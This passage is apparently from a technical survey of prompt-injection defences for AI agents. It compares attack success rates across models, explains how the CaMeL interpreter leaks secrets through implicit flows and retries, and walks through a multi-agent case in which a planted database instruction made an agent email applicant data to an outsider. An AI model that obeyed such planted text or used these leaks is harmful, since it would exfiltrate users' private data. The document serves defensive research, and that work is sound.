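Developers train models to ignore injected instructions, for example with an instruction hierarchy, and often add classifiers that look for attacks. Both approaches improved a lot in 2026. With either one, the agent can still replan in response to tool outputs, because the same model reads the outputs and chooses the calls.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results that Anthropic published in July for a test by the security company Gray Swan. They show how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts:

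| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection gave average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol was the least resistant of the three in these tests but the most resistant in Gray Swan's, so the ranking depends on the attacks. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time, so text that arrives through tools is still harder to defend against.

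Safeguards around the model can matter more than the model's own resistance to attack. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* cites Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which 31.5% of attempts in a web browser succeeded without the safeguards and 0.5% with them. An earlier chart from Anthropic gives 8.0% and 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's browser extension. Opus 4.8's higher rate without safeguards probably reflects a harder test. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios.

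But repeated attacks can still get past safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, a single attack without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences tested only against fixed attacks often fail once attackers adapt to them, so a low attack success rate on a fixed test may mean only that the test is out of date. GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, but Gray Swan's attackers got through 20.8% of the time within 15 attempts. Opus 5 did much better in Gray Swan's test, but Edelman and colleagues fooled it with forged user messages.

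Willison (2026) agrees that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against using such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because even 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out a better attack. CaMeL's protection against added calls holds regardless of which attacks anyone has tried, provided the request is trustworthy and the interpreter has no gaps. Researchers later found problems with both assumptions.

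### Two leaks in the interpreter

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can lose track of a secret when a program *doesn't* do something. Their example, based on a classic problem in computer security, goes roughly like this:

```
low = True
rich = True
if balance > limit:
    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

Suppose the balance is above the limit. The interpreter marks `low` as secret because its value changed under a condition that depends on the balance. Since `low` is now false, the program skips the line that would change `rich`, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as secret and the email goes out. If the balance is below the limit, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out, so the outsider can tell whether the balance is above or below the limit. CaMeL misses this leak because it tracks only the branch that runs.

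The second leak comes from retries. When a program fails, CaMeL can request another, but the retry loop is ordinary Python outside the tracked program. Whether a policy blocked an attempt may depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal one yes-or-no answer about it. Twenty answers are enough to identify one balance among about a million possibilities.

Both leaks occur only in certain programs, and an attacker who controls only tool outputs doesn't write the program. The practical danger therefore seems small as long as the request isn't malicious. But the leaks show that CaMeL's tracking is weaker than a mathematical guarantee, and Debenedetti and colleagues had left a formal proof to future work.

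Garby and colleagues offer a replacement, with a computer-checked proof that its tracking is correct. With GPT-5.2 and tracking on, their agent, Randori, succeeded in 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies. Part of the gain comes from letting the planner approve certain uses of untrusted data before it has read any. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking can stop this only by forbidding such payments, because the data did come from the file the user named.

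### When one agent's output is another's request

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. When one agent calls another, the second agent's "user" is the first agent, whose message may contain text from a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited this weakness in a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked an orchestrating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent read the applicants from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's privileged model treated the planted instruction as part of the request and added a step to its program to send the email.

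Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The mistake was the same as in Cline's workflow, which inserted the titles of issues filed by strangers into the agent's prompt.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects a call to another agent if the instructions depend on any tool output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Separating the inputs lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

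### Rules about the whole plan

A CaMeL policy judges one call at a time, so it can't easily require something to happen later. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that must close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a diagram of possible states and checks every path through it before any tool runs. One of their rules is

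AG( isolate the host → someone has already approved ),

where AG means "at every point on every path". If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the privileged model as a counterexample and asks for a new program. This saves the cost of running a long task that would fail at the last step.

CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote for this agent, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what the extension adds, not how often ordinary plans are unsafe. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies before the program runs. Others depend on facts such as who currently has access to a file, so some checks have to wait until it runs.

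Checking the plan doesn't make the values in it more reliable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes attacks that disguised advertisements as cookie notices or altered the pixels on the screen. The pixel attack got past two models that checked the screen in different ways. Setting the checks to catch more fake notices also made them flag more legitimate pages.
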